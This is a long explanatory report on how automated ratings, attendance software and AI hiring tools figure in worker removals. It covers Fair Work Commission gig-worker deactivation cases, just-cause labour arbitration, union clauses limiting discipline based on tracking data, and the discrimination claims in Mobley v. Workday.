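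Approval ratings can also mislead because unhappy customers may be more likely to leave one. Suppose a courier makes 1,000 deliveries and satisfies 980 customers, 60 of whom give a thumbs up. Of the 20 unhappy customers, 12 give a thumbs down. Only 7.2% of deliveries are rated, and the courier's approval is 60 out of 72, or 83%. The company would remove a courier who had satisfied 98% of customers. These response rates are invented, and the problem would disappear if happy and unhappy customers were equally likely to respond. A platform that wants to rely on approval ratings should find out whether they are.

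Ayyub's rating depends heavily on whether unrated deliveries are counted. The union says he had nine thumbs down in over 700 deliveries, or about 1%. If customers rated 7.2% of 700 deliveries, he would have about 50 ratings, and nine negative ones would put him at 82%. Both figures could be accurate, because the union counts customers who left no rating as satisfied and Uber Eats excludes them.

Platforms have a reasonable case for using ratings. The Minister accepts in the statement that they see little of the work and may have to rely on what customers report. A platform could make the scores fairer by comparing couriers who deliver to the same areas and waiting for enough ratings. It could also treat a low score as a reason to look into someone's deliveries. Ignoring unexplained thumbs down would be a poor solution, because many of the positive ratings presumably had no explanation either.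 Without the nine unexplained thumbs down, Ayyub's last 100 ratings would become 80 positive out of 91, or 88%.

### Removals after complaints

Most of the Fair Work Commission's published deactivation decisions concern complaints about what a driver did. The leading case is that of Mohammad Hotak, an Uber driver whose union says passengers assaulted him. According to the agreed dates set out by the Commission, Uber sent him a preliminary notice on 29 March 2025, he replied the same day, and Uber removed him on 8 April. He applied to the Commission the next day.

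Uber then restored his account and argued that the Commission no longer had power to grant a remedy. Piper Alderman's *Uber driver to be paid lost pay following unfair deactivation* reports that the Full Bench rejected this, partly because accepting the argument would encourage "tactical reinstatements". Uber conceded that it could not show that the removal was fair or that it had complied with the Code.

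The same decision set the standard of proof for later cases. When a worker disputes an allegation, the Commission decides for itself whether the conduct probably happened, and the platform must supply the evidence. The platform's reasonable belief that it happened is not enough, although it can be under the American honest belief rule or Britain's *Burchell* test.

In the Fair Work Commission case *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), Uber Eats had removed Khan in July 2025 after complaints from two customers, both of which he denied. One alleged in August 2024 that he had offered money for a kiss, and the other alleged in July 2025 that he had asked her personal questions at one in the morning. Each time, Uber Eats at first told him only that the complaint was about "inappropriate behaviour". When he asked which delivery the 2025 complaint concerned, a member of the Uber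 Eats safety team would give only the date. Khan guessed and described an apparently drunk male customer, but the complainant was a woman.

Uber Eats restored his account just after midnight on 20 July with a warning, then sent a preliminary deactivation notice that afternoon. Its witness explained that two different teams had made these decisions. Commissioner Sloan found both of its warnings too vague to satisfy the Code.

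The Commissioner then considered whether the conduct had happened. He accepted the 2024 allegation, "very much on balance", because the customer had given a consistent second account and location data put Khan at the address for about five minutes, though the data couldn't show what anyone had said there. He did not find the 2025 allegation proved, because it rested on a single message that nobody had followed up. Uber Eats had let Khan keep working after the 2024 complaint and removed him only after the one in 2025, so it had no valid reason to remove him. The Commissioner ordered Uber Eats to reactivate Khan and compensate him for lost pay.

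People were involved throughout Khan's case, and two of them telephoned him, but they didn't help him because they wouldn't tell him what he was being asked to respond to.

#### Why Uber and Amazon lost

Other decisions show similar failures. In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), the Fair Work Commission ordered reactivation because Uber had not complied with the Code. FairWork Mate's *[2025] FWC 3338* (2025) concludes from the case that platforms must give clear information about complaints. In *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber argued unsuccessfully that the Code did not apply because the worker had committed serious misconduct. Serious misconduct was also in dispute in *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), where the Commission found Amazon's removal of a worker unfair. The workers in these last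 two cases won reactivation and payment for lost earnings.

In May 2026 Commissioner Tran ordered Uber to reinstate a driver it had removed after a long series of complaints, including some about dangerous driving and inappropriate comments. Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* reports that the notices were too general for him to respond to them or look for relevant dashcam footage. When he asked for more detail, Uber's chatbot sent "nonsensical" replies. Uber has argued that it sometimes doesn't ask passengers for more evidence to avoid retraumatising them.

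#### Why Uber won other cases

Uber won against an Uber Eats courier it had removed after three complaints about his driving. According to FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant*, Uber sent him a preliminary notice a week before removing him, and the Commission found that it had complied with the Code. FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) describes a driver who lost his case after two riders separately complained that he had asked for payment outside the app.

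Uber also defeated three successive challenges from a driver it removed in September 2025 after four complaints. FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) reports that Deputy President Dean found Uber had issued warnings and considered the driver's responses. In May 2026 a Full Bench refused him permission to appeal. He then went to the Federal Court, which can correct legal errors but doesn't rehear the facts. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026) reported on 30 November that he lost there too. According to Head Topics' *Judge Orders Uber Driver to Pay Costs After AI-Generated Appeal Dismissed*, the judge blamed a language model for the "quasi-legal nonsense" in the driver's argument and ordered him to pay Uber's costs.

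The number of complaints doesn't distinguish the cases Uber won from those it lost. Uber won one case with two complaints and lost another with twelve, three of which were central to its decision (summarised in FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant*). Uber tended to win when the driver knew what he was accused of and had a chance to answer, and the company could show that it had considered his answer. Accusations about payment or driving are also easier to describe without identifying the passenger than accusations about a remark in the car, which may partly explain why Uber did better with them.

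### The standard of proof and the amended Code

Head Topics' *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations* reports an objection by Nicole Ashcroft, Uber's head of safety for Australia and New Zealand, that the Commission makes Uber prove that something happened when the Code requires only a reasonable belief. Uber appealed in June 2026 against the order, which also required it to pay the driver for a year of lost work. It complained that the Commissioner had given too little weight to evidence such as a passenger's photograph showing a speed of 119 km/h in a 100 zone.

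Ashcroft is right that a platform following every step of the Code needs only reasonable grounds, and that the Code treats a serious complaint as established if the worker doesn't adequately answer it. But the Commission applies the stricter test from Hotak's case only after finding that the platform did not comply with the Code. Uber could therefore often get the standard it wants by sending clearer notices and making the inquiries that a driver's answer calls for.

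Under changes the government announced around the time of Uber's appeal, platforms can describe a sexual harassment allegation in general terms and need not share details that identify the complainant. The change is well justified because a courier knows where his customers live. The Code already let a platform withhold information that might put someone at risk, but only on reasonable grounds, and in Khan's case Commissioner Sloan had refused to assume that such a risk existed.

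Workers in Khan's position may have to guess which customer complained and what about. Since they can no longer do much to test the allegation themselves, a reviewer could help by checking their account against location data or a second statement from the complainant. The changes don't apply to earlier cases, including the one Uber appealed. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber wants the government to go further, and that it took its concerns to Safe Transport Victoria in September 2026 after a Commission decision.

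None of this affects ratings, because no complainant needs protection from the courier and nothing stops a platform from disclosing its formula. The Transport Workers' Union claims that Uber has already responded to the union's wins with more "human led" processes and fewer deactivations, but it gives no figures. A useful figure would be how often reviewers now keep couriers rated below 85%.

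## Whether a system's record proves just cause in labour arbitration

If Ruth's warehouse had a union contract, an arbitrator could ask whether the software's record gave the company a good enough reason to dismiss her, and under a just cause clause the company would have to prove that it did. The Fair Work Commission asked roughly the same question about Ayyub's removal from Uber Eats.

### The elements of just cause

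Union contracts rarely define just cause. In *Labor Arbitration Decision, Firestone Building Prods. Co*, an award on a dismissal for absence, Areheart (2023) explains that the arbitrator decides first whether the worker did what the company alleges, and then whether the penalty was appropriate in all the circumstances. Areheart adds that fair treatment includes telling the worker the charges and hearing his side before dismissing him.

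Some arbitrators use a longer list. The best known is the seven questions that the arbitrator C. Daugherty set out in awards from the 1960s and 1970s. They cover whether the employer warned the worker of the consequences, investigated fairly, had substantial proof, treated other workers the same way and chose a penalty that fitted the offence. Daugherty thought a single "no" was enough to overturn a dismissal. Mittenthal and Vaughn call the tests "inappropriate and mischievous" because they replace judgment with a checklist, but report that many unions rely on them and many employers try to show that they have passed them.

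Even arbitrators who reject the checklist usually consider the same matters. An automated record can help with all of them but can't settle them all.

| Element | What the warehouse's software could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That Ruth received a warning after her sixth absence, and when | Whether the warning made clear that she could lose her job |
| Fair investigation | Which records a supervisor opened before the dismissal | Whether anyone asked Ruth for her side and took it seriously |
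| Proof | The dates of nine missed shifts | Why she missed them, and whether the entries are right |
| Equal treatment | What happened to everyone else who passed the limit | Exceptions that managers made without recording them |
| Proportionate penalty | Her years of service and earlier discipline | Whether dismissal is too harsh for these absences |

Arbitrators generally don't apply the courts' strict rules on computer output, so the company could easily put the record in evidence, and the parties would argue about its weight. But if the software had sent the dismissal letter by itself after the ninth absence, nobody would have heard Ruth's side, and the company would probably lose on that ground alone unless the contract allowed it.

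A log that proves uniform treatment once did more to establish just cause than it does now. In 1945 the arbitrator Whitley McCoy wrote that if management acts in good faith, investigates fairly and punishes like cases alike, an arbitrator should leave its penalty alone. An employer with a neutral absence limit and a good log would have come close to meeting that standard. Two years later another arbitrator, Harry Platt, asked instead what a reasonable person would have done, which lets arbitrators judge the penalty themselves. Mittenthal and Vaughn report that almost all arbitrators now follow Platt's approach, although railway arbitration still defers more to the employer.

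Cooper, Bognanno and Befort, in *How and Why Labor Arbitrators Decide Discipline and Discharge Cases*, analysed 2,055 Minnesota awards from 1982 to 2005, including 352 about attendance. Employers won outright in 49.7% of the cases and unions in 21.5%. In the other 28.8%, the penalty decided the result, because the arbitrator found that the worker deserved some discipline, but less than the employer had imposed.

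In one study, arbitrators found cause for some discipline in 1,614 cases and reduced the penalty in 592 of them, or 37%. A perfect record of what the worker did would not have helped the employer in those 592 cases. The study covers one state, predates the current software and probably over-represents public employers, so the percentage may be different today.

Cooper and colleagues also counted the reasons arbitrators gave for a lighter penalty in 454 of these decisions. The most common were that the punishment was too severe for the offence (34%), that the worker had a good record (33%) and that the employer had skipped the usual warnings and smaller penalties (27%). Length of service came next, at 23%. A company's software could store the worker's record, earlier penalties and start date, and could be designed to take them into account. It would be much harder to program it to recognise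 that a worker had acted in good faith (13%) or been provoked (5%).

### Attendance points

Arbitrators have ruled for decades on attendance policies that assign points for absences and penalize employees based on their points. A program that counts absences applies the same kind of rule, so these awards are the best available guide to how arbitrators might treat such a program.

Mittenthal and Vaughn object that no-fault plans leave the arbitrator only a mechanical count to check, but this objection is weaker if the union agreed to the plan. An employer that publishes its own table of penalties and applies it consistently has useful evidence that a dismissal was reasonable, but the arbitrator can still find the dismissal too harsh. Mittenthal and Vaughn say the arbitrator has to enforce a fixed penalty if the union negotiated it for a specific offence. Employers therefore have a good reason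 to get an absence limit into the contract before they let software apply it.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), Transdev Services dismissed a mechanic for lateness and absence under a points system in its contract with the Amalgamated Transit Union. The union argued that clerical errors had inflated his late arrivals and total points. In an award reported in March 2026, arbitrator Dinah Wagner found that the evidence still showed enough valid points to justify dismissal.

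The Firestone award gives more detail about why errors may not matter. Under the company's plan, four unexcused absences within six months put a worker into the attendance programme, which began with counselling. Each further absence within six months of the last led to a written warning, a written reprimand, a final written warning and then dismissal. A worker could therefore lose his job for missing eight days in two and a half years. Someone who left the programme and returned within twelve months skipped counselling and the first warning.

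The worker's return to the programme was the weak point in Firestone's case. One company document gave 23 February 2020 as the date he had left it, and another gave 11 July. The company called the February date a typing error for June. He returned in May 2021, which was within twelve months of the later dates but not of February. If February had been right, he should have started again with counselling, and his absences on 22 May and 13 August would have taken him only to a written reprimand, two steps short of dismissal. There was also no written record of the company counselling him in December 2019.

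Areheart accepted that "inconsistencies in dates are important" because every step depends on earlier ones. He upheld the dismissal anyway, after going through the absence records himself. He counted 27 unexcused absences between July 2018 and August 2021, none of which the worker disputed, and found that the company could have disciplined him sooner. The errors had therefore worked in his favour. (The award isn't free of clerical errors either, since its statement of the issue puts the dismissal in 2022, a year late.)

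This reasoning is persuasive about whether the worker was often absent, but less so about whether he had fair warning. Disciplinary steps exist to give people a chance to improve, and a warning that the company could have given in 2019 but didn't gave him no notice. He did get two formal reprimands in 2021, which he refused to sign but did not challenge, and his last absence came almost three months after the one that triggered the second reprimand. A worker with few absences who reached the last step only because of a wrong date would have a much stronger case.

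The contract may also have made a compromise difficult. It required the company to reinstate unjustly dismissed workers without loss of wages or seniority. Mittenthal and Vaughn observe that arbitrators are often reluctant to award substantial back pay to someone who did commit the offence, so clauses of this kind can lead them to uphold a dismissal. Areheart did not give that as a reason.

#### One minute late

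The Amalgamated Transit Union won a New York case over Lift Line's dismissal of a worker, even though nobody disputed her attendance record (*Matter of Arbitration Between Lift Line, Inc. and Amalgamated Transit Union*, New York Appellate Division, 2018). The contract incorporated an attendance policy with eight steps, ending in dismissal. Each lateness moved a worker up one step, and six months without one moved the worker down a step. This worker had been late seven times in a little over a year and was at step seven when a broken-down train blocked a rail crossing near work. She arrived one minute late, and Lift Line dismissed her.

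She had called ten minutes before her shift to say she might be late, and another employee had called to report the same delay. The arbitrator read the attendance policy together with the contract's just cause clause and decided that the policy did not have to be applied strictly in exceptional cases. He found the dismissal "overly severe", noting no evidence that the minute had caused any difficulty, and reinstated her with back pay.

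A lower court set aside part of the award and dismissed her again. In July 2018 the appeal court unanimously restored that part. The contract barred the arbitrator from changing its terms, but the appeal judges held that he had interpreted it without making a new rule for future cases. They acknowledged that the contract could be read differently. Under New York law, however, an award stands if the arbitrator offers "even a barely colorable justification" for it.

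Lift Line is in tension with Mittenthal and Vaughn's view that an agreed penalty leaves the arbitrator no choice. The contract contained both agreed steps and a general promise of just cause, and the arbitrator let the promise qualify the steps. Another arbitrator might have done the opposite, and the same court would probably have upheld that award too.

At Transdev and Firestone the unions disputed the count, and at Lift Line the union disputed the penalty. Three awards are too few to show which argument usually works, but they suggest what a union should prepare in a case like Ruth's. If the scanner or time clock made an error, the union needs to show that the total would have been below the limit without the error. If the count is right, the union needs facts the system did not record, such as a telephone call or a blocked crossing, and evidence that the company could have found them.

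Agreement to a penalty still seems to affect the outcome. In the Minnesota awards, 165 workers had been on "last chance" terms, under which a worker typically keeps the job in exchange for giving up the right to contest the penalty next time. Employers won 71% of those cases outright, compared with 48% of the others. But arbitrators may be more willing to make an exception to a points plan, because it covers everyone, while a last chance agreement covers one person who has already broken the rules.

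### Clauses that limit discipline based on technology

Some unions have negotiated clauses about the evidence itself. One of the most detailed is between UPS and the Teamsters, the union that represents its drivers. The 2013 version protected workers only from discharge on a first offence. It is reproduced in *Technology & Discipline* by Teamsters for Democratic Union, a reform caucus within the union that often criticises its leaders. Later, according to the group's *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*, the clause still allowed discipline short of dismissal.

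In 2023 the protection became broader. Under the text published by Teamsters Local 89 (2023), UPS may not discipline an employee "based solely upon information received from GPS, telematics, or any successor system" that tracks movements. Telematics is the data a vehicle sends, such as its speed, braking and seat belt use. UPS must confirm other violations that warrant discharge by "direct observation or other corroborating evidence". Before it gives a warning notice based only on these systems, it must already have spoken to the worker about an identical infraction. The clause is part of the national agreement that runs until 2028 (Teamsters, *UPS Agreements 2023-2028*).

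The restriction does not apply to dishonesty, which the clause defines as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. Teamsters (2023), the union's summary for members, omits this exception and says that the new language prevents any discipline based solely on technology. The caucus Teamsters for a Democratic Union has long argued that the exception defeats the rule. In *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"*, it complained that UPS had dismissed drivers for "falsification of records" over entries for attempted deliveries, and it says elsewhere that such discharges were "repeatedly upheld".

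Suppose a driver records an attempted delivery at 2.14 p.m., and GPS puts his van 200 metres from the address. Under the clause, UPS can rely on the GPS data alone if it accuses him of inventing the attempt to save time, but not if it accuses him of a careless entry. The data doesn't prove that he lied, because he might have parked round the corner and walked, so an arbitrator applying just cause should still ask for evidence of intent. The clause also helps the driver a little, since failing to remember accurately what the technology recorded does not by itself count as dishonesty.

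The meaning of "corroborating evidence" is also open to argument. If the driver's handheld scanner and the van's GPS both place him away from the address, UPS could say that each supports the other. The union could answer that the clause requires evidence other than tracking data, such as a statement from the customer. California's SB 947 raises a similar question because it lets an employer corroborate an output with the data behind it.

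Another UPS rule forbids using data from handheld devices to discipline drivers for "exceeding personal time." *Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology*, by the caucus Teamsters for a Democratic Union, describes a driver named Revels who cut his lunch short to reach business customers in time. UPS fired him after finding activity on his device during the break. The caucus says this broke the rule, but Revels had taken too little personal time, so the wording doesn't obviously cover him. He would have had a stronger argument that dismissal was far too severe a penalty for working through lunch.

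#### Cameras and AI alerts

The 2023 text also prohibits inward-facing cameras and audio recording in the cab, and UPS may not use forward-facing cameras for discipline. It may use driver-facing sensors to sound an alert when a driver seems distracted, and to coach people during training or their first thirty days. It may not use the sensors at any stage of discipline or as the only ground for failing a new driver. UPS describes cameras and sensors as tools in its safety programme.

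The World Socialist Web Site (2025), which is hostile to the union's leadership, argues that the alerts already break the contract. The device, a Lytx DriveCam, can detect distraction only by using AI to process input from its inward sensor, and the site says this makes it an inward-facing camera. That is a fair description of the technology, but the contract expressly permits sensors that trigger alerts about distracted driving. The union would have a better argument if alert data reached a manager who then disciplined the driver. According to a company notice quoted by the site, UPS has disabled that data in the vendor's portal.

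The clause does not mention AI. It covers systems that track or surveil movements, so it may not protect against every kind of score. If UPS rated warehouse staff as Ruth's employer did, idle time might be covered, but the number of wrongly sorted parcels probably would not. The contract also gives the union a way to respond to a significant technological change, because UPS has to provide details and meet the union before introducing it.

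#### Other employers

Law Insider's *Computer Tracking Devices* reproduces a shorter clause from TForce Freight, formerly UPS Freight. The company may not discipline a worker solely on information from GPS or other devices, except for conduct that creates imminent danger or "other conduct such as dishonesty or recklessness resulting in a serious accident". The punctuation doesn't make clear whether the accident requirement applies to dishonesty as well as recklessness. If it does, a false delivery record would almost never qualify. If it applies only to recklessness, the exception resembles the one at UPS.

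The Postal Service's settlements with the National Association of Letter Carriers (NALC) concern something closer to a productivity score. The Delivery Operations Information System projects how long a carrier's mail should take to deliver. A 2007 settlement, quoted in NALC's *Contract Talk* (2020), says that these projections "cannot be used as the sole basis for corrective action". A 2001 settlement had said that three projection systems would not be the sole basis for discipline. NALC (2016) also cites a 1985 settlement stating that "there is no set pace at which a carrier must walk".

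A postal handbook quoted in the 2001 settlement gives the stronger protection. According to NALC, it allows discipline for missing office standards only when the carrier's effort was unsatisfactory and "documented, unacceptable conduct" caused the failure. If the software projects seven hours for a carrier's route and he takes eight, a supervisor might satisfy a rule against relying "solely" on the projection by adding a vague remark that he seemed slow. The handbook would require the supervisor to show what the carrier did wrong, such as spending forty minutes talking to a colleague. A similar rule at the warehouse would require evidence of Ruth's conduct as well as her 57.

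The City of New York has taken a different approach for its own vehicles. Its telematics matrix lists conduct such as driving to a place unconnected with work, and states that an employee may receive a counselling memo, a reprimand or further discipline. The parties agreed that a counselling memo is not discipline and that the employee can't challenge it, although he has ten days to add a written response. The rule against challenges could hurt him later if the city cites several unchallenged memos as proof that it warned him. But the word "may" in the matrix leaves room for judgment, and Mittenthal and Vaughn note that arbitrators tend to review the circumstances when a contract doesn't make a penalty certain.

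| Employer | What the clause restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UPS (Teamsters Local 89) | Discipline based solely on tracking data; any disciplinary use of cameras or driver-facing sensors | Dishonesty |
| TForce Freight (Law Insider) | Discipline based solely on any device | Imminent danger, and dishonesty or recklessness on unclear terms |
| US Postal Service (NALC) | Discipline based solely on workload projections; discipline for missing office standards without evidence of conduct | Supervisors may use projections alongside other evidence |
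| New York City vehicles (City of New York) | None in the matrix, which sets out possible penalties | Employees can't challenge counselling memos |

DHL's 2022–2026 Teamsters agreement requires the company to disable driver-facing cameras and audio recording, Teamsters for a Democratic Union reports. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on using recordings as evidence, because nobody has to decide afterwards how much a recording influenced a manager. It also prevents drivers from using recordings to clear themselves.

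### Why so few awards are public

No public award from 2024 to 2026 seems to decide whether an AI camera alert or a productivity score proved just cause. The recent Transdev award concerns lateness points, and the free summary doesn't show how the company recorded them. The union caucus's claim that discharges for dishonesty were upheld at UPS is weaker evidence than a public award would be.

Part of the reason is that many cases never reach an arbitrator. Under the UPS contract, panels with equal numbers of company and union representatives hear grievances, and a majority vote at the national level is final. Only deadlocked cases go to arbitration. A panel could have dealt with dozens of disputes about GPS data without leaving any reasoning for outsiders to study.

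Written arbitration awards usually stay private. Cooper and colleagues explain that some parties never allow publication, some arbitrators never submit their awards, and publishers don't try to choose a representative selection from those they receive. They cite a study of Michigan dismissals from 1979 to 1982 in which employers' success rate was significantly higher in one publisher's awards than in unpublished awards, and significantly lower in another's.

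Individual employment arbitration is even more private. Its awards would be little help in understanding just cause even if they were public, because the workers normally have no contract that requires it.

Minnesota is a partial exception to the secrecy. Since the early 1980s, the state has required arbitrators on its roster to file their awards, which become public, though private employers and unions can ask to keep theirs out. Researchers have studied 2,055 cases from that archive, and it would be a sensible place to look for the first awards on AI cameras and productivity scores.

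## Whether software shields an employer or its vendor from discrimination claims

An arbitrator can reinstate Ruth simply because dismissal was too harsh a penalty for her absences, but to win a discrimination case she has to show disparate treatment or disparate impact. The company might answer that the software decided, so nobody had a discriminatory motive. It might also argue that a manager made the final choice, so the software's effect on different groups doesn't matter. Vendors use versions of both arguments.

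### When nobody meant to discriminate

Lack of motive is a good defence to a claim of disparate treatment. It has already worked for Workday, a hiring-software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that the company had intentionally discriminated against him because of his race and age. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he gave no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

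Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effect. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because knowledge is not enough under the law of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. She said Mobley could ask to restore the claims if he found evidence of intent.

The defence that the machine decided fails if a person gave the software a forbidden rule. An employer that tells a program to reject everyone born before 1986 has intentionally discriminated by age, because the person who wrote the instruction had a discriminatory motive, even though the program had none.

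Intent is harder to establish when someone keeps a rule after learning its effects. If Ruth's warehouse learned that its absence limit removed more women than men, a director would be discriminating intentionally if he kept the limit because he wanted fewer women, but not if he kept it because he wanted reliable attendance.

Sometimes only the vendor knows that its software discriminates. At the 2024 hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew this. An employer that did not know would therefore escape such a claim, and so would the vendor unless the law made vendors liable for the hiring work they take over. Judge Lin gave this gap as a reason to make them liable.

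### Biased ratings and biased data

An unprejudiced manager can act on information from a prejudiced person. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), the Supreme Court held in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) that a biased subordinate's act can be the proximate cause of a decision, meaning a cause close enough for legal liability, even when the decision-maker exercises their own judgment.

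Suppose the warehouse adds a supervisor's rating, worth up to ten points, to its software's score. Ruth's supervisor resents her medical leave and gives her 2 when her work deserved 8. Her total is therefore 57 instead of 63, below the minimum of 60, and an HR manager who doesn't know about her illness dismisses her. *Staub* fits these facts well, because the software only added up the numbers and the HR manager relied on a total that included the supervisor's biased rating. The company's best answer would be a reason for the dismissal that did not depend on the rating.

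The rule fits less well when the prejudice is in a model's training data. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Mobley alleges that one Workday feature detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends members of that group less often. Workday's lawyers said that the feature only connects employers to other companies' tools.

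If the allegation is true, managers may have discriminated intentionally against earlier applicants. But none of them did anything to the next applicant, who would have to argue that prejudice against other people caused her rejection. A court could accept that argument, especially if the same managers were still choosing applicants and knew what the software had learned from them, but doing so would extend *Staub* considerably.

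*Staub* does not fit cases where nobody was prejudiced. A model might mark down gaps in employment because people with gaps left earlier jobs sooner, and so reject many applicants who had taken time off for illness. Chang cites *Staub* as an analogy for the view that a biased input can still be challenged when a person approves the result. But the subordinate in *Staub* had a bad motive, while the model only produces unequal results. Someone rejected by the model would do better to claim disparate impact and use *Staub* only on causation, for the point that a person's later judgment does not automatically excuse what came before it.

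### When a manager makes the final choice

The argument that a person made the decision is weakest when the software has already removed most of the candidates. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at the warehouse, 400 of them aged 40 or over. The software passes 420 applications to a manager, who hires 20% of the remaining applicants in each age group.

| Stage | Aged 40 or over | Younger | Ratio of the two rates |
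|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 400 | 600 | |
| Passed by the software | 120 (30%) | 300 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Hired, as a share of those the manager saw | 24 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Hired, as a share of everyone who applied | 24 (6%) | 60 (10%) | 0.6 |

The manager treated both groups equally and can truthfully say so, but the software's ratio of 0.6 multiplied by her ratio of 1 is still 0.6. If the software had passed half of the older applicants too, she would have seen 200 of them and, at the same rate, hired 40, which is 16 more than she did. Careful review could not have corrected this, because she never saw the 580 people the software rejected.

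The screening figures are also much stronger evidence than the hiring figures. If age made no difference to the software, a screening gap at least as large as the one between 30% and 50% would occur by chance less than once in a billion times, and a hiring gap at least as large as the one between 6% and 10% about once in forty. In a smaller company, the hiring figures might not be evidence of discrimination even if the screening figures were still strong evidence of it.

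Suppose the manager notices that she has few older candidates and hires 40 of the 120, or a third. Now 10% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones are hired, and the company can point to a balanced result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held, as Chang summarises it, that one discriminatory part of a selection process can be challenged even if the overall "bottom line" is balanced. That makes sense in this example, because the software still turned away 80 older people who would have gone through at the younger group's rate, and hiring more of the others did not help them.

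*Teal* was a Title VII case, and Title VII covers race and sex but not age. The same point would clearly apply if the software had passed 30% of women and 50% of men. Courts disagree about whether rejected applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age. Judge Lin holds that they can, while the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that they can't.

The company can still win by justifying the screening stage, but it can't rely on the manager to justify a test she didn't run. If the older applicants failed mostly because they lacked a forklift licence that the job requires, the screening would probably be lawful despite the ratio of 0.6.

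An employer's position is better if the software rejects nobody. Suppose the manager receives all 1,000 applications, each with a score, and reads whichever she likes. The applicants then have to show that the scores affected her choices. She may honestly deny this, but she could be mistaken, since some participants in the University of Washington hiring experiment followed recommendations they had called unimportant. If the scores and her judgment are too mixed to separate, Title VII gives the applicants some help, because a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

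### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected at 1.50 a.m.

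In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers, which made the case a test of whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in other companies' hiring.

#### The agent theory

Workday argued that the federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. Judge Lin agreed in July 2024 that it is not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and several appeals courts have held a third party liable when an employer delegated a traditional function, such as hiring, to it. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had done this, so Judge Lin let his disparate impact claims continue.

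Workday argued at the hearing that a Ninth Circuit decision ruled this out. That decision protected supervisors from personal liability, partly because employers control their staff and have a reason to stop them discriminating. Judge Lin thought neither reason applied to a large vendor whose tools its customers don't closely control.

She also refused to distinguish between decisions made by software and decisions made by people. In a 1982 case, an outside administrator was liable as an agent for calculating retirement benefits from tables that favoured men. Under Workday's argument, she wrote, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system to do the same calculations.

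Her test is whether the software takes part in the decision. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. Nor would the company whose email service delivered the rejections. She thought Workday was different because Mobley alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, instead of "implementing in a rote way" the employers' own criteria.

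At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim. Judge Lin found it plausible that something common to Workday's tools had caused Mobley's rejections, given their number and timing and the variety of employers. One man's results would be weak proof that the tools harm a whole group, because each employer might have had its own reason for choosing someone else.

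#### The age collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. The proposed group covers anyone aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and was "denied employment recommendations". She defined that phrase to mean that Workday's artificial intelligence scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the result either reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection.

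Workday answered that it recommends nobody. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought that someone with a "low" result could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether someone with a "good" result could too.

Workday also argued that no single policy affected everyone, because customers choose whether to switch the features on and how much weight to give them. Judge Lin replied that the main question was whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, and that shared evidence could answer it however individual employers used the results. Her ruling answers the argument that a person made the decision, but only for now, because Workday can still try to prove that its customers' preferences caused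 any disparity, and it can ask her to break up the group.

The standard for granting the order was low, and its only immediate effect was to notify the group's members of the case. Workday had said that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period and warned that notice might bring in "hundreds of millions" of claimants. Judge Lin answered that this estimate ignored the limits in her definition of the group, and that an allegation of widespread discrimination was not a reason to notify fewer people.

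In July 2025 she added two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. To leave a customer out, according to Chang, Workday has to prove either that its tools gave that company no scores or rankings, or that the company didn't use the AI features for scoring or screening.

According to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, people had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit. By late April, Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) described "thousands" of plaintiffs. That is a tiny fraction of the number Workday had feared, though it may reflect how many people heard of the case more than how many were affected.

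#### The rulings of March and June 2026

In November 2025, Mobley's lawyers asked to add three named plaintiffs and claims about sex discrimination and California law. Workday moved to dismiss parts of the new complaint and again argued that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't allow disparate-impact claims by applicants. Its best new point was that an earlier ruling in the applicants' favour had relied on deference to the EEOC's reading of the statute, and that the Supreme Court had ended such deference in 2024.

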